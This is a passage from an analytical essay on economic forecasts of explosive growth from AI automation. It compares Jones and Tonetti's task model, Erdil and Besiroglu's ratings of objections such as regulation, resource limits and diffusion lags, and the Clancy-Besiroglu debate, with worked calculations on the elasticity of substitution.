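| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 (March) | σ = 0.5 (January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers, points a year | at least 2.2 | at least 3.6 | at least 6.2 |
| TFP growth lost without further automation | at least 57% | at least 87% | at least 134% |

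A loss of 134 per cent means that TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti also lowered their headline figure for machines' lead across all industries, from 5 points a year or more in the abstract of their February draft to 3 by March. Their estimate of the gain from automating all cognitive work fell from 50 per cent of GDP in January to less than 20 per cent in March, again because of σ.

Estimates from past machines may also be a poor guide to AI. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train a computer vision system before they can use it. In the model, firms employing 60 per cent of workers adopt AI by 2035, and the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. This fall is a reason to doubt that one constant can describe the whole transition, though it doesn't contradict a σ of 0.3, because an elasticity between labour and AI includes the decision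 to automate more tasks.

### If AI continues the past

For the simulation, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research uses part of total output, so automating production automates research too. New ideas make machines much better and workers slightly better. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback a flywheel.

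In the main calibration, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth, compared with the January figure of 19 per cent.

The simulation has three versions, each with a different assumption about the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes if machines do everything and falls to about 0.5 per cent a year if people keep 3 per cent. In this calibration, though, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so whether some work will always need people makes almost no difference to growth this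 century.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ, for the case in which the human share shrinks towards zero. If Φ is below 1, growth of income per person settles at

Φn / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite. In the March draft Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 per cent, so long-run growth is 19 per cent a year. The "continuation of the past" therefore ends in growth close to what some forecasters predict, but takes a very long time to get there.

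The long-run result is fragile, because Φ is so close to 1. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 per cent a year. In January Φ was 1.40, and growth exploded. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that links Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (w + x/(1−σ)) / g

where w is 0.5 per cent and g, the current growth of total output, is 3 per cent. The table applies it to half the measured automation rate, to the measured rate, and to the 4 per cent that they use for the computer industry.

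| Automation rate x | Φ with σ = 0.1 | Φ with σ = 0.3 | Φ with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% a year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% a year | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% a year | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

At the measured rate, whether growth eventually explodes depends on σ. At 4 per cent it explodes for any σ, and at half the measured rate it does not explode for any σ in the table. Economists would learn more about whether bottlenecks will hold back growth from a better measure of automation than from a more precise estimate of σ.

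### If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry

Jones and Tonetti's other calibration, which they call a break with the past, assumes that machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they did in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017. In this scenario, growth of income per person exceeds 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

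The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 per cent, instead of the actual rate of about 2 per cent. Its dates are therefore better read as years counted from when machines across the economy begin to improve as quickly as they do in the simulation. The explosion comes about 40 years after that change begins, so if it began in 2026, the explosion would come in the 2060s.

Jones revised the fast calibration after March to show faster growth. In slides for a talk in May, he renamed it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and showed growth reaching 13 per cent a year. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that growth reaches that rate in 2040 and that σ is 0.2. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so the increase since March presumably comes from machines improving faster.

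Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mix of both. Growth in 2040 could therefore range from a little over 2 per cent a year to about 10 per cent.

### What the critics would change

Coey published his criticisms of an earlier draft on 11 March. He accepts the paper as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change AI optimists' minds. Each of his three main objections concerns a different part of the model.

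If research concentrated on bottlenecks, as Coey expects, the automation rate x would rise. But inventors have always had good reason to replace labour, which has earned roughly two thirds of income since 1950, and the measured rate of 1.7 per cent already includes the results of their work. Coey therefore needs to explain why research will be better aimed at bottlenecks in future than in the past. AI may be the reason, but he gives no estimate of its effect.

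Coey would also add digital workers, AI systems that firms can multiply by investing in them. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper, and firms can already build more of them, which makes a digital worker another kind of machine. Adding it changes the forecast only if it is good at tasks that existing machines do badly, so this objection also amounts to arguing for a higher x.

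Third, Coey objects to the values of λ and φ in the research equation, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 and −2 using evidence from before current AI. He suggests that AI could raise both by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Because Φ is proportional to λ/(1−φ), raising φ from −2 to −1.85 would bring Φ from 0.95 to 1, the threshold for explosive growth. But even if φ rose to −1, making Φ about 1.4, income would become infinite only after roughly 118 years by Jones and Tonetti's approximation. Easier research therefore does little to bring rapid growth closer unless machines also improve faster or take over tasks more quickly.

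Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot show AI research speeding up ahead of other research. The simulation therefore cannot produce the software loop that some forecasters expect. He suggests using separate stocks for different kinds of ideas.

The March draft, dated 18 days after Coey's post, partly addresses the complaint about fitting the model to the past, because the computer calibration shows what a sharp break would do. But it still uses data that end in 2017. AI's effect on the whole economy may be larger or smaller than the behaviour of one industry before modern AI suggests.

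McCluskey expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some tasks for decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia and rewiring an old building. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He thinks this difference over the rate of automation explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones about growth.

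In the model, when human work is the bottleneck and σ is 0.3, growth of 30 per cent requires machines to take over 21 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the measured rate. McCluskey's forecast meets this requirement. If machines took over nine tenths of the remaining tasks within ten years, the rate would average 23 per cent a year.

He is right that the paper's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can't show the effects of recent AI. His main evidence for a faster rate comes from tests by METR, a research organisation, in which the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown rapidly. He assumes the trend extends to physical work, and cites robotics research in which better software made up for clumsy hardware. This evidence is about what machines can do, but x measures what firms have handed over to them.

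McCluskey also writes that Jones's model should produce his growth rates if given his assumptions. An early date for full automation is not enough by itself to produce them. In the March simulation, people invest 20 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year. Suppose machines can do everything from 2030 and their productivity then rises by 10 per cent a year, as in the computer calibration. For output to grow by 30 per cent a year, the stock of machines must grow by 20 per cent, which requires each unit of capital to produce 1.25 units of output a year. Rising from 0.4 to 1.25 takes about 11 years, so growth reaches 30 per cent in about 2041, close to McCluskey's date.

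If machines improve only as fast as they have in private business, about 4 per cent a year, the same calculation gives 33 years. Automated research or higher investment would shorten both periods. McCluskey's forecast therefore depends on capable robots arriving early, and on either rapid improvement in machines or much more investment.

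## How strong are the other objections when numbers are put on them?

Economists doubt very fast growth for reasons besides weak links between tasks. Ideas may keep getting harder to find, copper or electricity may run short, governments may restrict AI, firms may take decades to adopt it, and customers may prefer to deal with people. Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers on most of these objections in their 2023 review. They think explosive growth is plausible, so they are not neutral, but they concede a good deal to the objections.

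### How the review rates each objection

Erdil and Besiroglu's review assumes AI that can do most or all of the work people now do, and covers nine reasons why growth might still stay below 30 per cent a year. According to Epoch AI's summary, they consider how extreme some quantity would have to be for each objection to hold, rather than attaching a growth rate to it. They then rate the chance that each objection would block explosive growth, with "unlikely" meaning 10 to 33 per cent and "very unlikely" meaning 1 to 10 per cent. The last column of the table is not theirs.

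| Objection | Rating | Effect on growth if true |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Delays it, or prevents it if nearly worldwide and lasting |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Caps output and slows building |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Delays it |
| AI that is hard to control or rely on | Unlikely | Caps output |
| Growth missing from the statistics | Unlikely | Hides it |
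| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Prevents research from speeding it up |
| Preference for human work | Very unlikely | Caps output |
| No speed-up from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | No mechanism given |
| Limits set by physics | Very unlikely | Caps output |

A delay postpones the gains or spreads them over more years, while a cap on output, such as one imposed by a bottleneck task, still allows fast growth until output gets close to it.

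The thresholds in the review come from models, but the ratings are judgements. Only the rating for scarce inputs starts from a calculated probability. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and Erdil and Besiroglu count one new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of population. A statistical rule for rare events gives a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold, though one past bottleneck is very little evidence for any percentage. Erdil and Besiroglu lowered this estimate to "unlikely" because land and energy seem plentiful.

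Overall, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", or 33 to 66 per cent, if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives. The estimate in their introduction seems to factor in the chance that such AI arrives, but they explain in a footnote that they argue only for the conditional estimate. They call any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low.

### Ideas get harder to find

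*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved every 13 years, so research effort had to double every 13 years just to keep growth in income per person constant.

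How much this limits growth depends on the returns to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32, a figure from the same work. In the long run, technology would then grow by 1.7 per cent a year if research effort doubled every 13 years, and by 25 per cent a year if it doubled every year. Research effort would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year for technology alone to produce 30 per cent growth. Nvidia's total computing capacity has grown at almost exactly that rate. AI systems doing research could therefore make up for ideas becoming harder to find, if chips were the only input they needed and the chip boom continued.

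If machines also do the production, the objection holds only with more extreme numbers. At the estimated returns to research of 0.32, growth accelerates as long as doubling all the inputs that firms can build raises output by more than 60 per cent. If land and other fixed inputs have a 5 per cent share of income, returns to research would have to fall below 0.05, less than a sixth of the estimate, to stop the acceleration. These conditions do not show how soon growth would reach 30 per cent, and Erdil and Besiroglu admit that it might stop accelerating before reaching that rate.

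In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond expects the return of 0.32 to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. He compares AI workers to Qatar's guest workers, whose pay is low because their supply is almost unlimited. One more worker adds little when everything else is fixed, but in the models that produce explosive growth, firms add equipment along with the workers. Hammond also cites the halving of research productivity as evidence against explosive growth, but a return of 0.32 already implies that productivity falls as research effort grows, so this counts the same fact twice. The return may fall further, as he predicts, but he doesn't say how fast.

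Hammond has a stronger argument, based on Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. Suppose TFP stands at 100 and gains 1 point a year. AI would have to raise the gain to 30 points for growth to reach 30 per cent. After ten years TFP would stand at 400, and the same 30 points would be growth of only 7.5 per cent. Hammond therefore expects a temporary, possibly dramatic acceleration. But the pattern comes from centuries in which people did all the research, so it may not hold once machines do it.

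Newer evidence challenges the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* concludes that millions of AI researchers might not bring a boom, because something else is holding firms back. It suggests slower spread of ideas between firms, an ageing population and regulation as possible causes.

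Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms may now be patenting smaller ideas. Even if the finding is right, a drag that takes one or two percentage points off every firm's growth would hardly matter in an economy growing at 30 per cent, though it could explain disappointing productivity since 1980. The drag would matter much more if it stopped most firms from using new ideas at all.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate the research objection very unlikely to block explosive growth because their reinvestment calculation needs no new technology. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as they assume, an AI worker would cost $150,000 instead of $15,000, and the economy would have to save all of its output to grow at 30 per cent. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall to offset the difference would take a little over eight years.

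### Energy, land, minerals and building time

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Elsewhere they say that people use 0.01 per cent of that sunlight, which would allow ten-thousandfold growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand nearly seventyfold.

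Even if output needed as much land and energy per dollar as it does now, it could grow at 30 per cent a year for 16 years before land ran out and 26 years before energy did. These limits therefore allow explosive growth but cap how long it can last. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, similarly think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year, which would exhaust the Earth's energy resources within decades instead of millennia. A thousandfold increase in electricity use takes 234 years at 3 per cent and 49 years at 15 per cent.

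Minerals could become scarce sooner, because mines take years to open. The International Energy Agency, cited in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), projects that copper demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, or 2.7 per cent a year. If copper supply grew at that rate while economic output grew by 30 per cent a year, the copper needed per unit of output would have to fall by 21 per cent a year. The paper also repeats a claim that even ordinary demand growth will require six large new mines a year until 2050, but this comes from a mining executive, who has an interest in predicting shortages.

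The usual reply is that high prices lead people to find substitutes. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, and Simon won. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound. *Photons = Tokens* accepts that Simon was right about ingenuity but adds that substitution takes time and capital. At 30 per cent growth, the economy would have less than three years to adapt to each doubling of demand.

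Erdil and Besiroglu left robots out of the price of an AI worker, although they mention that a spot-welding robot costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, the saving rate required for 30 per cent growth would rise from 20 per cent to 83 per cent. If robots cost $20,000, it would be 36 per cent. Office work needs no robots, and mass production would make them cheaper, but their cost is a much tighter constraint than sunlight.

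*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay about how fast AI could expand physical production, argues that growth need not wait for robots. It estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Individual workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. All three figures are guesses, and the third would require a huge movement of workers out of offices.

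Construction time lowers the growth rate directly. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which actual investment catches up with planned investment only gradually. If the average delay is τ years and growth without delays would be g₀, actual growth g satisfies

g · (1 + g·τ) = g₀

| Average delay | Actual growth if g₀ is 30% | g₀ needed for actual growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 39% |
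| 3 years | 19% | 57% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% |
| 10 years | 13% | 120% |

They conclude that delays of a few years can be ignored because the other inputs are more uncertain. This is fair if growth without delays would be 60 or 100 per cent, but if it would be just above the 30 per cent threshold, an average delay of one year is enough to bring it below.

Some estimates of growth without labour shortages are that high. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Damon Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. He found that output would double about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. But a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that such estimates may be too high for factories that run on solar panels.

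### Regulation and public resistance

Governments could restrict the computing power and data used to train AI, or require humans to supervise it in courts and hospitals. Whether such rules prevent explosive growth depends on how much of the world economy they cover and how long they last.

Bans on full automation would have to cover nearly all of world output to prevent rapid world growth, because a partial ban would mostly delay it. Suppose that countries producing 10 per cent of world output allow full automation and grow at 30 per cent a year, while the rest ban it and grow at 2 per cent. The first group would produce half of world output after nine years, or after 19 years if it started with only 1 per cent. A small group might struggle to obtain chips and raw materials, which would slow its growth.

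Limits on the computing power used in training also weaken over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. If AI in general improved that fast, a limit left unchanged for ten years would by the end allow systems that would have needed 180 to 10,000 times as much computing power at the start. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to keep lowering it and monitor more and more computers.

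Erdil and Besiroglu draw a historical parallel with England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is evidence that technology leaks across borders, but weak evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, since England was using the machines as fast as it could. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, and many countries did restrict it for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu think the economic and military rewards of AI are so large that it will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control.

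Hammond argues that growth fast enough to overcome regulation would involve "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change". He may be right that planning systems and courts could not handle an economy that doubles every three years, but he does not say what growth rate they could handle. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that no technology has yet offered a tenfold rise in output, so there is no good precedent for how hard governments would try to stop such a technology.

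### Diffusion lags

New technologies often take decades to affect productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained that factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the building around the work. The delay was similar for computers. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

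A lag like this is a serious obstacle to 30 per cent growth. If the gains from AI arrive evenly over 40 years, output must rise more than 36,000-fold for growth to average 30 per cent. A hundredfold gain would add 12 per cent a year, and a tenfold gain 6 per cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gains would arrive unevenly. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of today's tasks every year, σ is 0.5, and workers move to the tasks that remain. Output grows by 2 per cent a year at first, by 4 per cent when half of the tasks are left, and by 23 per cent when a tenth are left, because each year's automation removes a larger share of the remaining bottleneck. But this assumes that the last tasks are automated as quickly as the first. If firms automate 1 per cent of the *remaining* tasks each year, as in Aghion and colleagues' main example, growth stays at 2 per cent.

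The review considers slow automation only as a matter of computing power and data. Its authors think full automation would come at most 30 to 40 years after AI's first noticeable economic effects, and they call an 80-year gap implausible. None of the nine objections is about firms taking decades to reorganise around technology that already works. Unlike the review, Epoch AI's summary lists automation that takes a century or more among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

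An AI that can do a whole job might spread faster than electricity did, because a firm could give it the work of an existing employee without rearranging the building. New firms could also start with AI staff and take customers from slower rivals. However, the Economic Innovation Group cites research suggesting that ideas now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, so competition may do less to spread AI than this argument implies.

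Mismeasurement may explain part of the lag. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on training and new ways of working. Statisticians count the cost but miss most of the value created, so measured productivity falls and then rises. If this uncounted investment grew from nothing to 10 per cent of output over ten years, measured growth would be about one percentage point a year too low. An error of that size is enough to hide the whole effect that many economists forecast, but not growth of 30 per cent.

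### Demand for work done by people

If customers insist on human teachers, therapists or waiters, those jobs become bottlenecks however capable the machines are. People still pay to watch human chess players, for example, although computers play better. The size of the effect depends on what share of work customers want people to do and how readily they accept other goods instead. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much output could rise before these jobs capped it, assuming displaced workers move into them.

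| Share of work reserved for people | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million times | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 1 million times | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 4,100 times | 128 times | 8 times |

Ten years of 30 per cent growth would raise output 13.8-fold. With σ at 0.7, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider realistic, customers would have to reserve 46 per cent of work for people to prevent that growth. With σ at one third, 17 per cent would be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 5 to 10 per cent realistic. They give no data for either that range or their preferred σ, so their rating of "very unlikely" depends on two guesses.

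If displaced workers could not move into the reserved jobs, the figures in the last column would fall to between 2 and 4.5, too low for a decade of explosive growth. It is unlikely that none could move over several decades, but some would be poorly suited to the reserved jobs, as some former programmers would be to nursery teaching.

Hammond makes a different argument about demand. He doubts that output can grow beyond what people can enjoy, since even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day. Such a limit must exist at some level of wealth, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude. Investment can also keep output growing for a while even if consumption lags, although Hammond expects this to eventually leave factories without customers.

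### Do moderate objections add up to a strong one?

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be the product of their chances of failing. If the five rated "unlikely" each have a 20 per cent chance of blocking it and the four rated "very unlikely" each have a 5 per cent chance, the product is 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 27 per cent. It is 57 per cent with every rating at the low end of its range and 9 per cent with every rating at the high end. The claim that estimates below 20 per cent are unreasonable therefore doesn't follow from the ratings alone.

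Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall chance higher because the objections are correlated. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, for example, it will find ways around several bottlenecks at once. A low σ would strengthen the objections about regulation, unreliable AI and human preferences. Multiplying the ratings as if they were independent counts these shared causes more than once.

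Adding up the objections can also count the same tasks more than once. Suppose that σ is 0.5, the law reserves 10 per cent of tasks for people, customers want people to do 10 per cent, and AI is too unreliable for 10 per cent. If all three apply to the same tasks, such as a doctor's decisions about treatment, people keep 10 per cent of tasks and output can rise a hundredfold. If they apply to different tasks, people keep 30 per cent and output can rise only elevenfold, which is too little for a decade of explosive growth, although any one of the objections alone would allow it.

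Delays add up only when they come one after another. Ten years of legal disputes, five years of construction and fifteen years of reorganisation take thirty years in sequence, but only fifteen if they all begin at once. A lower cap and a longer delay reinforce each other, as the average growth rates show:

| Total rise in output | Spread over 15 years | Spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 36% a year | 17% a year |
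| 11 times | 17% a year | 8% a year |

Erdil and Besiroglu mostly ask whether each objection would be enough on its own to prevent explosive growth, so their ratings largely miss cases in which several weaker objections combine to prevent it. These combined effects are a reason to put the chance of explosive growth below 27 per cent, though correlation between the objections is a reason to put it higher. The review does not estimate the size of either adjustment.

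## Where do the two sides fail to answer each other?

Forecasters and sceptical economists have occasionally argued with each other directly, so readers can check which arguments each side answered. Clancy and Besiroglu had the fullest debate, in the spring of 2023. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review Davidson's report on explosive growth, and he replied to some of them in writing.

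### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

Besiroglu started by putting the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent. Clancy started at 10 to 20 per cent, and thought most of that chance lay near the low end of the explosive range. Clancy pointed out that growth of 20 per cent a year would fit about 90 years of progress into a decade, and he doubted that growth models still work so far outside past experience. Besiroglu replied that growth had probably sped up about as much after the invention of farming and again in the Industrial Revolution. Clancy agreed, but said that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. He added that electricity and computers had not raised American growth.

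Besiroglu answered that AI, unlike electricity and computers, could fully replace workers, so the number of workers and inventors would again grow with output. Clancy responded with a simplified version of Aghion and colleagues' model of gradual automation, in which inventors must complete every task on a long list. Each year, machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks and free researchers for the rest, but each task also needs 1 per cent more hours, so growth stays at 2 per cent unless automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

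Clancy's model was about invention, but Besiroglu replied with an argument about production. He said that even if 25 per cent of the economy's tasks could never be automated, automating the rest could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred. Clancy would therefore have to show that people will keep roughly a quarter or more of all tasks, or that automation will take about a century.

Neither of them named the elasticity of substitution, σ, on which this threshold depends. Growth of 20 per cent a year for ten years multiplies output by 6.2. The task model gives the share of tasks that people would have to keep to make that impossible, however many machines did the rest:

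| σ | Share needed if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | Share needed if they stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | any share |
| 0.3 | 28% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 46% |

Clancy's model corresponds to the top row, since it allows no task to make up for another. Besiroglu's threshold of about 25 per cent is close to the figure for a σ of 0.3 with workers who move. But at that σ, output could rise only about sevenfold if people kept a quarter of the tasks, and his factor of ten to a hundred requires a σ between 0.4 and 0.7. If either had stated a value for σ, they could have seen how much of their disagreement was about σ and how much was about which tasks AI will be able to do.

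Clancy instead argued from history that growth had stayed steady even as machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who did calculations by hand. Rising wages, he added, had always given firms a reason to automate the remaining work. Besiroglu then agreed that explosive growth most likely requires accelerating or full automation, which was the closest the two came to agreeing in the debate.

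Besiroglu argued that automation should speed up because AI that had every human skill could take over many tasks at once, whereas older machines each took over a small part of production and forced firms to make expensive changes around them. Firms could also buy more computing power much faster than they could train engineers. He said the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, a 100-million-fold increase, though doubling at that pace gives only a millionfold increase. Clancy remarked that this extra computing had not yet made the economy grow faster.

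Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI. A robot apprentice might have to learn a trade as slowly as a human one, because its training data would come from doing the job. Crops take a season to grow, and medical researchers have to wait for diseases to progress. Some of the new intelligence would also go into contests that produce nothing, such as advertising wars between rival products. Besiroglu replied that engineers could launch a hundred experimental rockets at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy called many of these replies speculative.

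By the end, Besiroglu had widened his estimate to between 25 and 75 per cent, while Clancy gave no new figure. They had not settled how quickly firms would hand tasks over to capable AI. Clancy proposed that they meet again when income per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 per cent growth and six years at 20 per cent.

### The reviews of Davidson's report

Benjamin Jones's review first questioned Davidson's suggestion that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent a year, another tenfold rise was conceivable. Jones objected that this ratio depends on how slow growth was in the distant past, which nobody knows well. If early growth was close to zero, growth has since risen by an almost infinite factor, and the same reasoning would allow an infinite rate in future. He thought history showed only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

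Davidson agreed that he should put less weight on the ratio. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 who reasoned as Jones did would have ruled out growth of 3 per cent, because growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points until then. His example is a reason not to dismiss fast growth out of hand, though he said it was far from proving that 30 per cent is possible.

They also found that they had different economies in mind. Davidson observed that if everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, world income per person would be a hundred times higher. Growth of 30 per cent a year would achieve that in 18 years and would not require radically new products such as flying cars. Jones had assumed that the 30 per cent referred to the United States or another technologically advanced country. He thought that poor countries fail to catch up largely because of corruption,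 conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson replied that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply those skills directly. Specifying world output removes the confusion about which economy is meant, but they still disagreed about what keeps countries poor.

The most useful exchange was about bottlenecks. Jones wrote that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 per cent. Davidson did the same calculation with a σ of two thirds, which he considered standard, and found that output would quadruple. In the task model with displaced workers idle, Jones's 50 per cent corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Their answers differ only because they used different values of σ.

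Jones answered a claim about the growth rate with a ceiling on income. Choosing a period makes the two comparable. Spread over ten years, Jones's figure adds about 4 per cent a year and Davidson's about 15. That leaves a disagreement about σ, which later work has not resolved. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 gives a gain of 35 per cent, while the 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu consider realistic gives a fivefold increase.

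The other economists who reviewed the report did not all side with Jones. Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at about zero because he expected limits on demand and output to prevent it. Paul Gaggl doubted that such growth could last but thought a few decades of it was conceivable.

### Which AI do they mean?

Besiroglu defined the AI under discussion as able to do "most or all tasks" that people do. Clancy, in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth*, told his newsletter readers that the same debate was about AI that can do any mental work. Only Besiroglu's definition includes manual work. Clancy's list of bottlenecks begins with the possibility that nobody builds good enough robots, which is an objection to the narrower kind of AI he described but not to Besiroglu's.

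They also differed on whether the AI was only able to do the work or was already doing it. Besiroglu's 65 per cent applied to an era in which AI "automates the vast majority of tasks", whereas most of Clancy's bottlenecks concerned how slowly capable AI would reach that point. If Clancy had thought that capable AI had a 25 per cent chance of leading to automation on that scale, he could have accepted Besiroglu's 65 per cent in full and still put the chance of explosive growth at 16 per cent. A shared definition would not have ended the dispute, but it would have shown that much of it was about adoption.

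In early 2024, the journalist Timothy Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, published interviews with several people on both sides. The article separated the question of how fast the economy would grow given human-level AI from the question of how likely such AI is in the next few decades. Its writer found less disagreement than expected on the first question. The two sides look further apart than they are when an economist thinking about chatbots answers a forecaster thinking about robots that can fix a toilet.

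The agreement was fairly loose, though. The people interviewed accepted that human-level AI would have a large economic effect, but many doubted that growth would reach 30 per cent. Clancy and Besiroglu had tried to set the second question aside by assuming advanced AI, but still began with probabilities at least 45 points apart.

### How long would fast growth have to last?

Jones calculated that 25 years of 30 per cent growth would make people about 1,000 times richer. Americans now have roughly 100 times the income needed to survive, so he reckoned this would take ten times all the progress in human history. Over a century, incomes would grow 250-billion-fold. Davidson replied that ten years of such growth would be like the past hundred years at 3 per cent, and that much early progress had gone into feeding more people rather than making them richer. Jones accepted that he might have overstated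 the comparison and said that a decade of 30 per cent growth seemed more plausible.

Gaggl estimated how long fast growth could continue before people had everything they could want. He assumed that nobody can consume more than $4 billion a year, a figure based on a recent yearly rise in Bill Gates's wealth. If average world income grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 46 years. The $4 billion is a guess, but even a much lower limit would allow a decade of explosive growth. Agreeing on a period therefore removes most of this mismatch, since objections to a century of 30 per cent growth often don't apply to ten years of it.

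### Reasons without weights

During the debate, Besiroglu asked Clancy why he was so confident that explosive growth was unlikely. Clancy replied with his long list of bottlenecks without attaching a number to any of them, so the list doesn't show how he reached his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Besiroglu was not much more precise about regulation. He said it was plausible that regulation would hold growth back, but he wasn't confident that it would.

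Clancy said that no single bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth. He expected materials to hold back some sectors, regulation others and slow experiments still others, until little of the economy was unaffected. A reader might try to reconstruct his figure by assuming ten independent obstacles, each with a 15 to 20 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth, which would leave an 11 to 20 per cent chance that it happens. But that calculation assumes that any one obstacle could prevent it alone.

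His argument needs an estimate of how much of the economy would be held back in total. If 20 different bottlenecks each left 2 per cent of tasks to people, people would still do 40 per cent of all tasks. With σ at 0.5, that is just about enough to rule out a decade of 20 per cent growth, even if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. The objection could then be compared with Besiroglu's forecast, but the two sides would probably still disagree about the 40 per cent.

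### Who has to prove what?

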